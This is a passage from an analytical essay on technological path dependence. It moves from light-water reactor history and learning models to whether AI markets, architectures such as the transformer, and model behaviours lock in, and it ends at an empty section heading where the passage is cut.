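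Light water reactors also have a safety advantage that counts against his comparison. Their water is both moderator and coolant, so losing it tends to stop the chain reaction, though the fuel stays dangerously hot. In a CANDU reactor, losing coolant slightly speeds up the chain reaction, and shutdown systems are needed to stop it.

The winning design, the light-water reactor, has also changed since then. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies* (1992) describes ten proposed reactors. One, a large pressurised light-water reactor from Westinghouse and its Japanese partners, cut power density by 15 to 20 percent to increase its safety margin. Two mid-sized light-water models were designed to cool themselves in an emergency by passive means such as gravity and natural circulation. The gas-cooled and sodium-cooled proposals also claimed passive safety.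 The descriptions came from the companies selling the reactors, and the committee did not vouch for them. Even so, they suggest that some of light water's weaknesses could be fixed without switching to another type of reactor.

They also make it hard to accept the strong claim in Park's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* (2012) that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Engineers did develop alternatives, at least on paper, but utilities and governments rarely bought them. In Nuclear Engineering International, Lindberg finds no push towards other reactor types after the accidents, and expects that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors would more likely end nuclear building altogether than shift it to other designs.

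The case therefore gives good evidence that naval needs and political haste led to the choice of light water, and weaker evidence that the design was worse. The history would support the claim about chance even if light water were the best design, since neither Rickover nor the officials in a hurry chose it for being the best.

### Learning about payoffs

By one estimate that Cowan cites, finishing the first nuclear plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and finishing the second lowered it by another 4 percent. Savings that shrink this fast leave a newcomer only a few plants behind, so they can't easily explain a permanent lock-in. The newcomer's harder problem is finding buyers for its first few plants.

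In Cowan's second mechanism, buyers don't know how good each option is and learn only about the ones they try, so they might never discover that another is better. He compares them to a gambler at a slot machine with several arms, each paying out at a different unknown rate. The gambler has to choose between playing the arm that has paid best so far and trying another that might be better.

Suppose that design A works well half the time, as everyone knows. Design B is new. It is equally likely to be a good design that works 80 percent of the time or a poor one that works 30 percent of the time. Its expected success rate is 55 percent, so the first buyer tries it, and it fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is good falls to

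$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = \frac{2}{9}.$$

B's expected success rate is now about 41 percent, so the next buyer chooses A, and so does every buyer after that. A's results provide no information about B, so buyers' estimate of B stays low. If B was good, it had a one in five chance of being dropped after this first trial, and it could still be dropped later even if it succeeded at first.

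Buyers who underrate a design stop using it and so never discover their mistake, whereas if they had overrated it, they would have kept using it and eventually found out.

More trials of B would have been worthwhile. If a thousand purchases remain, using twenty of them to test B would lose fewer than two successes on average. B still has a two in nine chance of being good, in which case the remaining 980 buyers would gain 294 successes by switching to it, so the expected gain is about 65 successes. But the buyer who runs a trial bears all of its expected loss and gets almost none of the later gain. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that Cowan's model appears to involve an avoidable, third-degree error, because a planner who counted the benefits to later buyers could do better. The planner would still sometimes choose the worse design, because even a patient planner has to stop testing a design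 that keeps failing.

The British engineer Christopher Hinton raised a related worry at a United Nations conference on atomic energy in the 1950s. High pressure was the right idea for steam engines, but Hinton recalled that an explosion of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engine had killed eight men and set the steam engine back by many years.

Safety is especially hard to learn about in this way because serious accidents are rare. The National Research Council reports that American utilities wanted new light-water reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. A competing design that averaged one such accident every 10,000 reactor-years would be ten times as dangerous, but it would have about a 37 percent chance of running for 10,000 reactor-years without one. A popular design can therefore look safe for decades even if it is more dangerous than a rival that people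 stopped trying after one early accident.

### How lock-ins end

A rival technology can sometimes enter the market through a new use. Some customers may need something that the leading technology does badly, and their purchases give the rival the trials it lacks. In Nuclear Engineering International, Lindberg suggests that new reactors could start with industrial heat, desalination or waste management before they compete to supply electricity. Light-water reactors were helped in the same way by submarines, which gave them a protected first market.

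A converter between standards can also weaken a lock-in, because people who switch to the new standard no longer have to give up everything that works with the old one. In the 1890s, rotary converters let power stations that generated alternating current supply customers whose equipment needed direct current. A much better successor can win without a converter, but a converter makes it easier. Reason notes that moving from DOS to an Apple Macintosh meant throwing out a lot of hardware, while moving to Windows did not.

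Regulation and changes of ownership matter most when no single user can afford to move first. Puffert gives the example of Britain's small coal wagons, which the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking in 1915. Coal mines owned many of the wagons, and the law required railways either to carry them at set rates, however outdated they were, or to compensate the owners. A railway that modernised would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The historian Scott estimated that replacing the wagons and related equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. Nobody replaced them until the government nationalised both mines and railways after the Second World War.

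Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as a way to deliver coal in convenient amounts, but Scott found that few customers benefited from this. The case is a better example of a costly lock-in than QWERTY. It also shows how much a lock-in can depend on rules that a government can change. Rules can also make it harder to switch designs. Lindberg argues that reactor regulation developed around light-water reactors, so a regulator with detailed requirements for pipes and pressure vessels may have no easy way to license a reactor cooled by something else.

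### What carries over to AI

AI developers, like reactor builders, learn by building and operating their systems. Governments that see AI as a contest between nations have a reason to hurry. Customers may treat one another's purchases as evidence of quality, as utilities did with reactors. Developers can also commit to much larger systems before they have long experience with smaller ones. If the feared harm is rare and severe, years of ordinary use will provide little evidence of which design is safer.

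AI models differ from nuclear reactors most in durability. The utilities in the National Research Council assessment asked for reactors with a design life of 60 years. An AI company can replace its main model within a year and can change the behaviour of a model already in use. AI therefore doesn't fit Cowan's assumption, which follows the economist Kenneth Arrow, that a technology improves but each machine, once built, does not. A safeguard shown to work at one company could reach another company's customers in months, without anyone having to replace a physical plant. Converters are also cheap, because a programmer can write software that sends the same request to any of several companies' models.

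This makes AI less likely to get stuck with a bad design because of the systems already in service. It does much less to keep developers from rejecting a good design after a disappointing early trial. If the first company to try a safety method finds that it makes the model less useful, others may drop the method before anyone learns whether a better version would have avoided the problem. Small experiments cost far less in AI than in nuclear engineering, so a second trial is easier to arrange. But a method whose benefits appear only in the largest systems could fail every cheap trial, and each failure would make an expensive trial harder to justify.

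## What being first to deploy has been worth in AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a free "research preview" and said it wanted users' feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. In an April 2026 interview, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, remembered "a little bit of a buried launch" in the week of Thanksgiving, according to PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search latency and Google's 180bn bet*. The holiday was the week before. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026.

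OpenAI was not the first company to build a system of this kind, and arguably not the first to let the public try one.

### The systems that stayed inside

Google published a paper on a conversational model called Meena in January 2020 and announced a later one, LaMDA, in May 2021 (Thompson, 2023, *Google Bard*). Google called LaMDA a research breakthrough in the blog post announcing it (*LaMDA*). In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Google opened a version of LaMDA to public testers in the United States through a trial called AI Test Kitchen.

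Explanations of why Google stopped there vary by speaker and date. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, blames worries about public relations and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had embarrassed its maker. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* presents his account and rates the unreleased system as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. In December 2022, Google's staff asked whether the company had missed a chance. Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that a company of its size had to be careful because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which cites a CNBC report. By 2026 Pichai was putting more weight on quality. He told his interviewers that the internal LaMDA was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had a higher bar for releasing products.

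These reasons are compatible, since a toxic chatbot would have damaged Google's reputation. But the 2022 explanation is about harm to the company, and the later one is more flattering. Nemade's product was never publicly tested against ChatGPT, so the claim that it was as good depends largely on the accounts of people who worked on it.

Anthropic also held back the first version of its model Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead. According to the company's own account in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), written months after the decision, it began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had a chatbot called Sparrow, which its researchers had also trained on human feedback. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test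 now* pointed out at the time that Sparrow could look up current information on the internet, which ChatGPT could not.

Google built a conversational system and showed one to a limited public before OpenAI did, but OpenAI was the first to reach a mass audience. Google announced its answer, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It initially offered Bard only to "trusted testers" and planned to widen access in the following weeks (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*).

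The order of release depended partly on the companies' circumstances. Google, unlike smaller companies, had a search business to protect. An observer who knew this in 2021 might have guessed that a smaller developer would go first, though probably not which one or in what month. Anthropic was also small but waited, for its own reasons.

### Pioneers and early leaders

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) showed that the first company in a market has much less of a lasting advantage in market share than business researchers once thought. Earlier studies had overstated the advantage because they relied heavily on surveys of companies still in business and let those companies say whether they had been pioneers.

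Studying only the companies that survived, and relying on their own accounts of who was first, both make going first look better than it is. Suppose a hundred companies each open a new market, half of them fail, and the survivors hold an average of 20 percent of their markets. Counting the failures as zero, the average pioneer has won 10 percent, but a researcher who asks only the survivors will report 20, an error called survivorship bias. Companies' own accounts can inflate the estimate further, because a successful latecomer may sincerely believe that it was first. Many people credit Procter & Gamble's Pampers with creating the market for disposable nappies, although another brand, Chux, had already been on sale for decades.

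Golder and Tellis used publications from the time each market began to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that did well over the long run were more often "early leaders", their term for companies that had the largest share when the market first grew quickly. These early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

ChatGPT looks more like one of the study's early leaders than one of its pioneers. Chatbots had been available to the public for years, and a history based only on survivors would leave out failures such as Tay. The finding that pioneers often fail is therefore weak evidence against OpenAI's prospects. The finding about early leaders is mildly encouraging for OpenAI, but only mildly, because an early leader has by definition already succeeded at something. Whatever made customers choose it, such as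 good management or a better product, may also explain why it lasted. The long delays in the study also suggest caution in declaring the AI market settled after four years, although AI products change much faster than products such as nappies.

### Users stayed while the technical lead moved

ChatGPT's growth is the best evidence that OpenAI's early lead has lasted. Twelve times as many people used it each week in September 2026 as in 2023, even though Google, Anthropic and others had by then released comparable assistants. But the whole market was growing too, so ChatGPT's share of users may have fallen. It is also unclear from the totals whether people stay with ChatGPT because switching would be troublesome, because they have never looked at anything else, or because they like it.

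OpenAI's lead in capability did not last nearly as long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks the top score on an index that combines tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held first place for roughly a year. From about April 2024 other companies took the lead, usually briefly and by small margins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

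In Arthur's model, a technology that has locked in never loses its lead, so 17 changes of leader in little more than two years are evidence against lock-in of technical leadership. They don't show that anyone can compete for the lead, because it can pass among a few rich companies for years while everyone else stays well behind.

Competitors are not far behind, though. The best open models, whose weights anyone may download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company can't charge much for a formerly leading model once a competitor hosts a similar one at a lower price. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of running a model of GPT-4's quality fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

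Anthropic kept its first Claude away from the public in 2022, but arriving after ChatGPT did not shut it out of the market. Its revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the end of 2024. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If that is right, it doubled about every three months for 19 months. A run rate isn't a year's actual revenue, though, and growth this fast can stop abruptly.

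### How businesses choose models

Anthropic's rise could mean that business customers readily leave one supplier for another. The evidence suggests that most of them don't.

Demirer and colleagues studied companies that pay to send requests to models from their own software. They took most of their data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one interface, and some from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. On OpenRouter, a model typically led for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year.

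The release of a new Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic mainly drew usage away from older Sonnet models and had little effect on usage of other companies' models. Some successful releases by Google and xAI did not immediately reduce usage of any other model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin's work was discussed, concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from another company's customers.

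Market shares can change this much without much switching because the market is growing so fast. Suppose a company starts with all ten customers in a new market and never loses one. If the market grows to a hundred customers and the ninety newcomers divide evenly among this company and four others, it will have 28 customers, and its share will have dropped from 100 percent to 28. Anyone who looked only at market shares would think customers had left. Such growth is realistic for AI. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses' spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year.

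The same arithmetic suggests that a lead may become harder to overturn when growth slows. While most customers are new, a late entrant can succeed without taking any from competitors. Once most potential customers have a supplier, the entrant will have to win them away, and switching costs, which hardly affect market shares today, could begin to protect the leader.

The share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of these firms still sent more than 90 percent of their requests to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that they were trying out alternatives without relying on them. Their Azure data predate Anthropic's arrival on that service, so they would overstate a firm's loyalty to OpenAI if it used OpenAI's models through Azure and Claude through Amazon.

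*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses newer and more detailed records, licensed from OpenRouter and running to April 2026. Only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and the typical application sent all its requests to one model. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for firms, because a firm may run several applications, each with a different model. It still suggests that programmers tend to choose a model for a task and keep using it, even on a service built to make switching easy.

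Businesses that sign up for a service like OpenRouter are unusual, and they probably switch between models more often than others do. OpenRouter's figures also leave out the many large customers that buy directly from the developer or through a cloud company. Its rankings are therefore not a reliable measure of market share across the whole industry.

#### Which users stay

*State of AI* (2026), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). It grouped each model's users by the month they first used it and counted how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but a few did not. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, considerably more than in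 later groups.

*State of AI* suggests that these models kept their early users because they were the first to do some valuable job well enough. People who needed that job done built their software and routines around the model and then had little reason to switch. People who arrived later had more models to choose from and drifted away. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never had a loyal group of users, supposedly because neither was the first to solve an important problem.

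The retention figures alone can't establish this idea. The people who try a model in its first month may be those who want it most, and they would probably stay longer even if leaving were easy. Some users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later, which suggests that they had compared alternatives and preferred DeepSeek. The figures may also understate how well developers keep customers, because someone who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor counts as lost to the old model even though Anthropic still has the customer.

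If the explanation is right, the advantage goes to whoever first makes a particular task practical, and this can happen again with each new task. Programming is the clearest example. For most of the period that *State of AI* covers, Anthropic received more than 60 percent of OpenRouter users' spending on programming. OpenAI received about 2 percent in July 2025 and about 8 percent by late November. OpenAI's own sales channels probably account for some of that gap, but launching the first popular chatbot did not make OpenAI dominant among these programmers.

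The change was faster in role-play and storytelling, where closed models' share of use fell from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent by late in the year, leaving open models with the majority.

### What could make an early lead grow

People who expect OpenAI or another company to pull away usually have one or more of six mechanisms in mind.

OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to learn from its users, whose conversations can show a developer where a model fails and which answers people prefer. The evidence that this data gives a company a strong advantage is weak, and the record since 2024 counts against it. OpenAI had the largest audience but lost its technical lead to companies with far fewer chatbot users. The gains from ordinary conversations may level off early. Records of specialised work, such as long programming sessions, may be worth more, but developers commonly promise business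 customers not to train on their data.

Revenue pays for computing power, which developers need both to train new models and to serve customers. There is good evidence that computing power is scarce and that money buys it. Pichai said that Google's annual capital spending had grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion, and that the company still couldn't meet demand. The case that being first provides this advantage is weaker, because revenue protects large, well-financed companies against small ones regardless of which came first. Google could fund its late start from advertising, and Anthropic had $8 billion from Amazon.

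Shortages can also help the companies that are behind. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper by Fradkin, raises the possibility that limited capacity will keep any one company from capturing the market, since a provider that runs short of chips has to turn customers away or slow its service. Pichai thinks shortages also limit how far ahead any leading laboratory can get in research, because all of them face roughly the same ones.

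**Habit and stored history.** A person who has used one assistant for years knows its quirks, and the assistant may have a record of their projects and preferences. If they switch, they have to explain those again. This is probably the most plausible reason for ChatGPT's users to stay, but it is also the least well measured. User totals can't separate this effect from other reasons for staying, and OpenRouter's figures mostly cover programmers. A study could test the effect by comparing users who are equally satisfied with an assistant but have different amounts of history stored in it, and tracking who leaves when a better one appears.

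People's existing habits may matter as much as new ones. Google now shows AI-written summaries above its search results, and PPC Land puts their audience at 1.5 billion people. These people didn't choose an assistant the way ChatGPT's users did, so the two audiences aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that is late with a chatbot can reach a very large audience with its AI if people already visit it every day for something else.

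**Developer tools and interfaces.** Software written around one model needs testing and adjustment before it works well with another. This could explain the loyal groups in *State of AI* and why each firm concentrates its requests on one model. The work involved seems modest, however. Many companies accept requests written in the format that OpenAI introduced, which makes OpenAI easier to leave. On OpenRouter, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became the most used reasoning model within months of its release, after a launch period in which xAI gave it away.

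**Talent.** Good researchers may prefer to work where the best models and the most computing power are, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave. The team that led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, included several people who later founded Anthropic, so experience gained through OpenAI's early lead went to a competitor. One such case doesn't show whether researchers move toward or away from the leading companies on average. Settling that would take hiring records from across the industry.

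**Brand.** People who have heard of only one assistant will probably try that one. Business customers also seem to pay for something other than measured quality. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores but handled less than 30 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. They suggest that customers may care about reputation, privacy or support, or that the tests miss real differences in quality. Of these explanations, only reputation is a matter of brand. A famous name can also slow a company down, as it did at Google in 2022. Dean explained then that the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", in the words of a CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast*.

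The six advantages could work together. For example, income could buy chips to improve a product people were already used to. Even so, together they were too weak to keep OpenAI technically ahead or to stop a competitor from growing its revenue 65-fold.

### Where lock-in is visible

No individual model has come close to lock-in. Customers replace even the most successful models within a year or so, usually with a newer one from the same company.

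Competition has increased among companies that sell models to businesses. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that this measure fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal competitors to five. Individual business customers switch suppliers less readily than this suggests, and their tendency to stay may matter more once there are fewer new customers to win.

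There is a stronger case that the early years have settled which companies can compete at the top. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that a model typically offers the best quality for its price for only a few months, but that most leading models come from the United States or China. It also calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few companies dominate it, and attributes this to the cost of entry. Newcomers have been able to enter, as the number of developers working on language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, but most of the growth has been in open models. Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter in April 2025 and the same number in December. This is only partly evidence of path dependence, because high costs might have produced a small group of leaders in any case. The early years may have had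 more effect on which companies are in that group than on its size.

ChatGPT's consumer audience is the most likely place to find lock-in to a single company. It has grown through years in which OpenAI was often not ahead technically. Habit and familiarity could explain this, but so could most people being content with any good assistant and having no reason to look for another. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how people new to AI assistants choose one, and how many of ChatGPT's users would leave if it became noticeably worse than its competitors.

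ChatGPT's users are attached to a company and a product name rather than to a particular model. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced the model behind that name since 2022, and most users have stayed. If habit keeps them there, OpenAI can strengthen or weaken the safeguards for a billion people in a single update and lose few of them.

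## What later AI systems inherit from early ones

The technical lead in language models has often passed from one firm to another since early 2024, but nearly every leading model has been a transformer. Nearly all were also the same kind of product, a polite assistant that answers in tidy prose and declines certain requests. A design can therefore persist even when the leading firm changes. How much this matters for safety depends on what new systems inherit from earlier ones, and why.

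### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the computers and software of its day, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, the family of programs that includes the transformer. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the links between them. Backpropagation, the standard way of working out those adjustments, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it twice by 1988. In 1989 they combined it with convolutional networks, a design suited to images. Yet the field did not widely accept deep neural networks, which have many layers, until the 2010s.

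Neural networks were hard to run on ordinary computers because most of their work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids takes a billion multiplications, but none of the million numbers in the result depends on any other, so a machine with enough processors could calculate them all at once. An ordinary computer's central processor carries out its instructions more or less in turn and fetches data through a single channel to memory. Engineers built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few people bought them to pay for the next version.

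Graphics chips solved the problem by accident. Manufacturers developed them for video games and film, where a computer has to do the same simple calculation for every point on a screen. In the 2000s researchers found that these chips also multiplied matrices well. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in 2012, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

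In Arthur's terms, the demand for realistic video games was a small event in the history of AI. It had nothing to do with whether neural networks were better than symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write down facts and rules of reasoning. Symbolic AI had also been lucky, because LISP and Prolog, the programming languages most AI students had to learn until the 1990s, suited logic and made neural networks awkward to build.

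This history is better evidence of delay than of permanent lock-in. Neural networks eventually succeeded, and they needed large datasets as well as suitable chips to do so. An idea that never had suitable hardware leaves little record, so any list of ideas that hardware held back will consist mostly of ones that later succeeded. Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

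### Why the same chips suited the transformer

Before 2017 the usual language model was a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. At each step the network combines the next word $x_t$ with a running summary $h_{t-1}$ of everything before it:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

A recurrent network must calculate its summaries of a text in order, one word at a time, which wastes much of the capacity of a chip built to do thousands of sums at once. A transformer compares words with each other directly, so during training it can process every word of a text at the same time. A 1,000-word text takes a recurrent layer 1,000 steps in sequence and a transformer layer only a few. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) identifies this parallel processing as the transformer's practical advantage. Within two years, transformers led most of the standard tests of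 language processing.

Recurrent networks were the established design for language processing when the transformer arrived. According to *Citations Are Late* (2026), which covers language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022, their share peaked at 43 percent in 2016 and fell to 7 percent by 2022, while the transformer's rose from zero to 47 percent. A dominant architecture was displaced in six years, along with the tools and expertise built around it, which counts against any claim that AI architectures lock in firmly. But the transformer ran on the same chips as recurrent networks and made better use of them. Matrix multiplication on graphics chips survived the change, and a new architecture that suits those chips has a much easier time than one that doesn't.

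The transformer then spread to other kinds of data. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) traces the building blocks of neural networks in 55,997 software projects. Among the combinations of architecture and task that it counts, the share of transformers for vision rose from 8 percent in 2020 to 20 percent in 2023.

This success now influences hardware design in turn. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays for itself only if its use lasts more than three years. Chip designers therefore build for models that already have customers. Hooker cites the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, as an idea that suffered. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication.

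An architecture that needs less computation can still be more expensive to train if existing chips run it slowly. Suppose a new architecture needs 40 percent less arithmetic than a transformer for the same quality, but current chips carry out its operations at a quarter of the speed. Training it will take 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times as long, so an engineer who compares the costs will reject it.

The transformer has rivals. The number of comparisons it makes between words grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling a document quadruples them. State-space models such as Mamba, published in 2023, avoid this growth by returning to a running summary of fixed size. Mamba's inventors had to write special low-level code to make it fast on graphics chips. AI21, Nvidia and IBM have since released hybrids that mix state-space and transformer layers, so the transformer may change by absorbing parts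 of its rivals. Text diffusion, a more radical alternative, refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion might prove better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware, though this is a warning and not a measured result.

Old models can also remain in use because they are built into other people's software. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source projects and found 381 different pre-trained models in them, 61 percent of which were transformers. Almost two-thirds of the models dated from 2019 to 2022, although the sample ran to 2024. A company can quickly replace the model behind a chatbot, but software that contains its own copy of a model keeps it until a programmer changes it.

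### Has AI research narrowed?

An architecture is harder to replace if few people work on alternatives. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in 1.84 million papers posted to a preprint server up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers and used a statistical method to sort the vocabulary of the abstracts into topics, keeping more than 550 after discarding the generic ones.

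They measured diversity in three ways. The balance measure considers only how evenly research is spread over the topics. Weitzman's measure adds up how different the topics are from each other and ignores their size. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two considerations:

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}.$$

Here $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the research, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is greater if they rarely appear in the same paper. If two unrelated topics, at distance 1, each have half the research, the index is 0.5. If one grows to 90 percent, the index falls to 0.18. If their shares instead stay equal but the topics become closely related, at distance 0.2, the index falls to 0.1.

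Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017, while Weitzman's measure generally levelled off earlier. Diversity therefore mainly stagnated, with only hints of decline. The stagnation is still striking because the field was growing so fast that 60 percent of all the AI papers had appeared after 2018.

Research involving companies was narrower than the rest on all three measures. It concentrated on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and the computing this needs, and included less work on health, ethics and other AI methods. Companies accounted for about a tenth of the participation in AI research, but their papers received about twice as many citations, and most of that gap remained after adjusting for year and topic. However, the narrowest organisations appeared to include Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as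 well as Google and Microsoft, so the divide is not simply between business and universities.

None of this proves that companies steered the field, because they may have recognised a promising approach sooner than others. Klinger and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the variety in university research may have come from inertia, or from a lack of the skills and computers needed for newer methods.

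Studies with data up to 2025 find further concentration. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) analysed 7.18 million papers published since 1990. In computer science, the concentration of keywords and citations was flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose. AI's share of the discipline's publications grew from 40 percent in 2017 to more than 55 percent in 2025, while the shares of computer systems and theory research fell. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked five AI publication venues. At one that specialises in language, the number of papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025, while the number on older tasks, such as picking out names in a text, stayed flat.

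*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the terms that papers use and found that topic diversity fell almost linearly in computer science but did not change in physics or mathematics. Health and life sciences also seemed to narrow, especially after 2022. But papers can look alike because they follow the same template, and much of the narrowing disappeared when the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases.

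These studies all measure which topics researchers work on, not which designs they use. A thousand papers on large language models could include a hundred attempts to replace the transformer, and AI can take up a growing share of computer science research without AI research itself becoming narrower. The studies therefore give good evidence that researchers increasingly work on the same subjects, but weaker evidence that they neglect alternatives to the transformer.

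### Tests and tools that favour the incumbent

Attention can give a class of models a real advantage. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how, once a class of models wins recognition, more people adapt and tune it, which raises its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add in *Making Intelligence* (2023) that these scores then attract more money and effort. They point out that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which handle uncertainty with explicit probabilities, would perform after as much investment as neural networks have had.

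Researchers can partly avoid dependence on existing hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which also helps create a market for them. This advice may be hard to follow for a doctoral student who needs results this year.

Schieferdecker extends Hooker's idea to organisations that use AI agents to write software, and calls the result the "software engineering lottery". An organisation's existing specifications, tests, tools and skills affect which agents it can use well, so an agent may spread because it fits them, whatever its other merits. The organisation then adapts its work to that agent and comes to depend on it, which Schieferdecker calls software production lock-in. This dependence is deeper than reliance on a finished program or a cloud provider, because the organisation needs a particular supplier's model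 to change its own software.

One could test this by comparing what it costs organisations to change agents after six months and after three years. Open standards, which she recommends, would lower that cost but would not necessarily make the design easier to replace. If every new agent has to work with the specifications and tests that suited the old one, organisations will keep the same conventions even when they change suppliers.

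### Three routes by which behaviour spreads

A model's manners and refusals can also pass to later models, including those of other companies.

The least deliberate way that later AI systems inherit traits from earlier ones is through text on the web. People post their conversations with AI assistants and publish articles that assistants wrote, and developers collect this text to train new models. Because a language model learns to predict its training text, it tends to continue a conversation with an assistant as earlier assistants did. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 passages in which an AI system introduces itself, and 800 of them use the name ChatGPT. A model that has learned only to predict such text will introduce itself as ChatGPT about 80 percent of the time, whichever company built it.

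Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This is a clear sign that V3 learned from ChatGPT's output, but it doesn't show how. DeepSeek might have trained the model on ChatGPT's answers directly, or the answers might have been in text collected from the web. A model that gives its own name correctly may still have learned from another model's output, because a developer can correct the name with a few training examples or a line of hidden instructions.

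Developers can deliberately pass on one model's behavior to another through distillation, in which they train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford took LLaMA, a Meta model trained only to continue text, and trained it further on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did. A student can also pick up the teacher's tone and patterns of refusal.

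In a richer form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training brings the student's probabilities $p_S$ closer to the teacher's $p_T$ by reducing a measure such as

$$D(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

which is zero when the two agree on every token $v$. If the student gives "yes" and "no" equal chances and the teacher gives them 80 and 20 percent, the measure is about 0.22. A single answer of "yes" from the teacher would contain much less information. A company has full access to these probabilities for its own models and for open ones, but usually sees only the text that a competitor's closed model produces. The richer kind of inheritance should therefore be more common within companies than between them.

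Developers also copy one another's interfaces and methods, such as training on human feedback. Many have copied OpenAI's request format, which separates a business's standing instructions from the user's messages. The default instruction for Alibaba's Qwen models includes the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", which also appeared in OpenAI's early examples for programmers.

A method transmits less than distillation does, because a company that copies training on human feedback still writes its own instructions for the raters.

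### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

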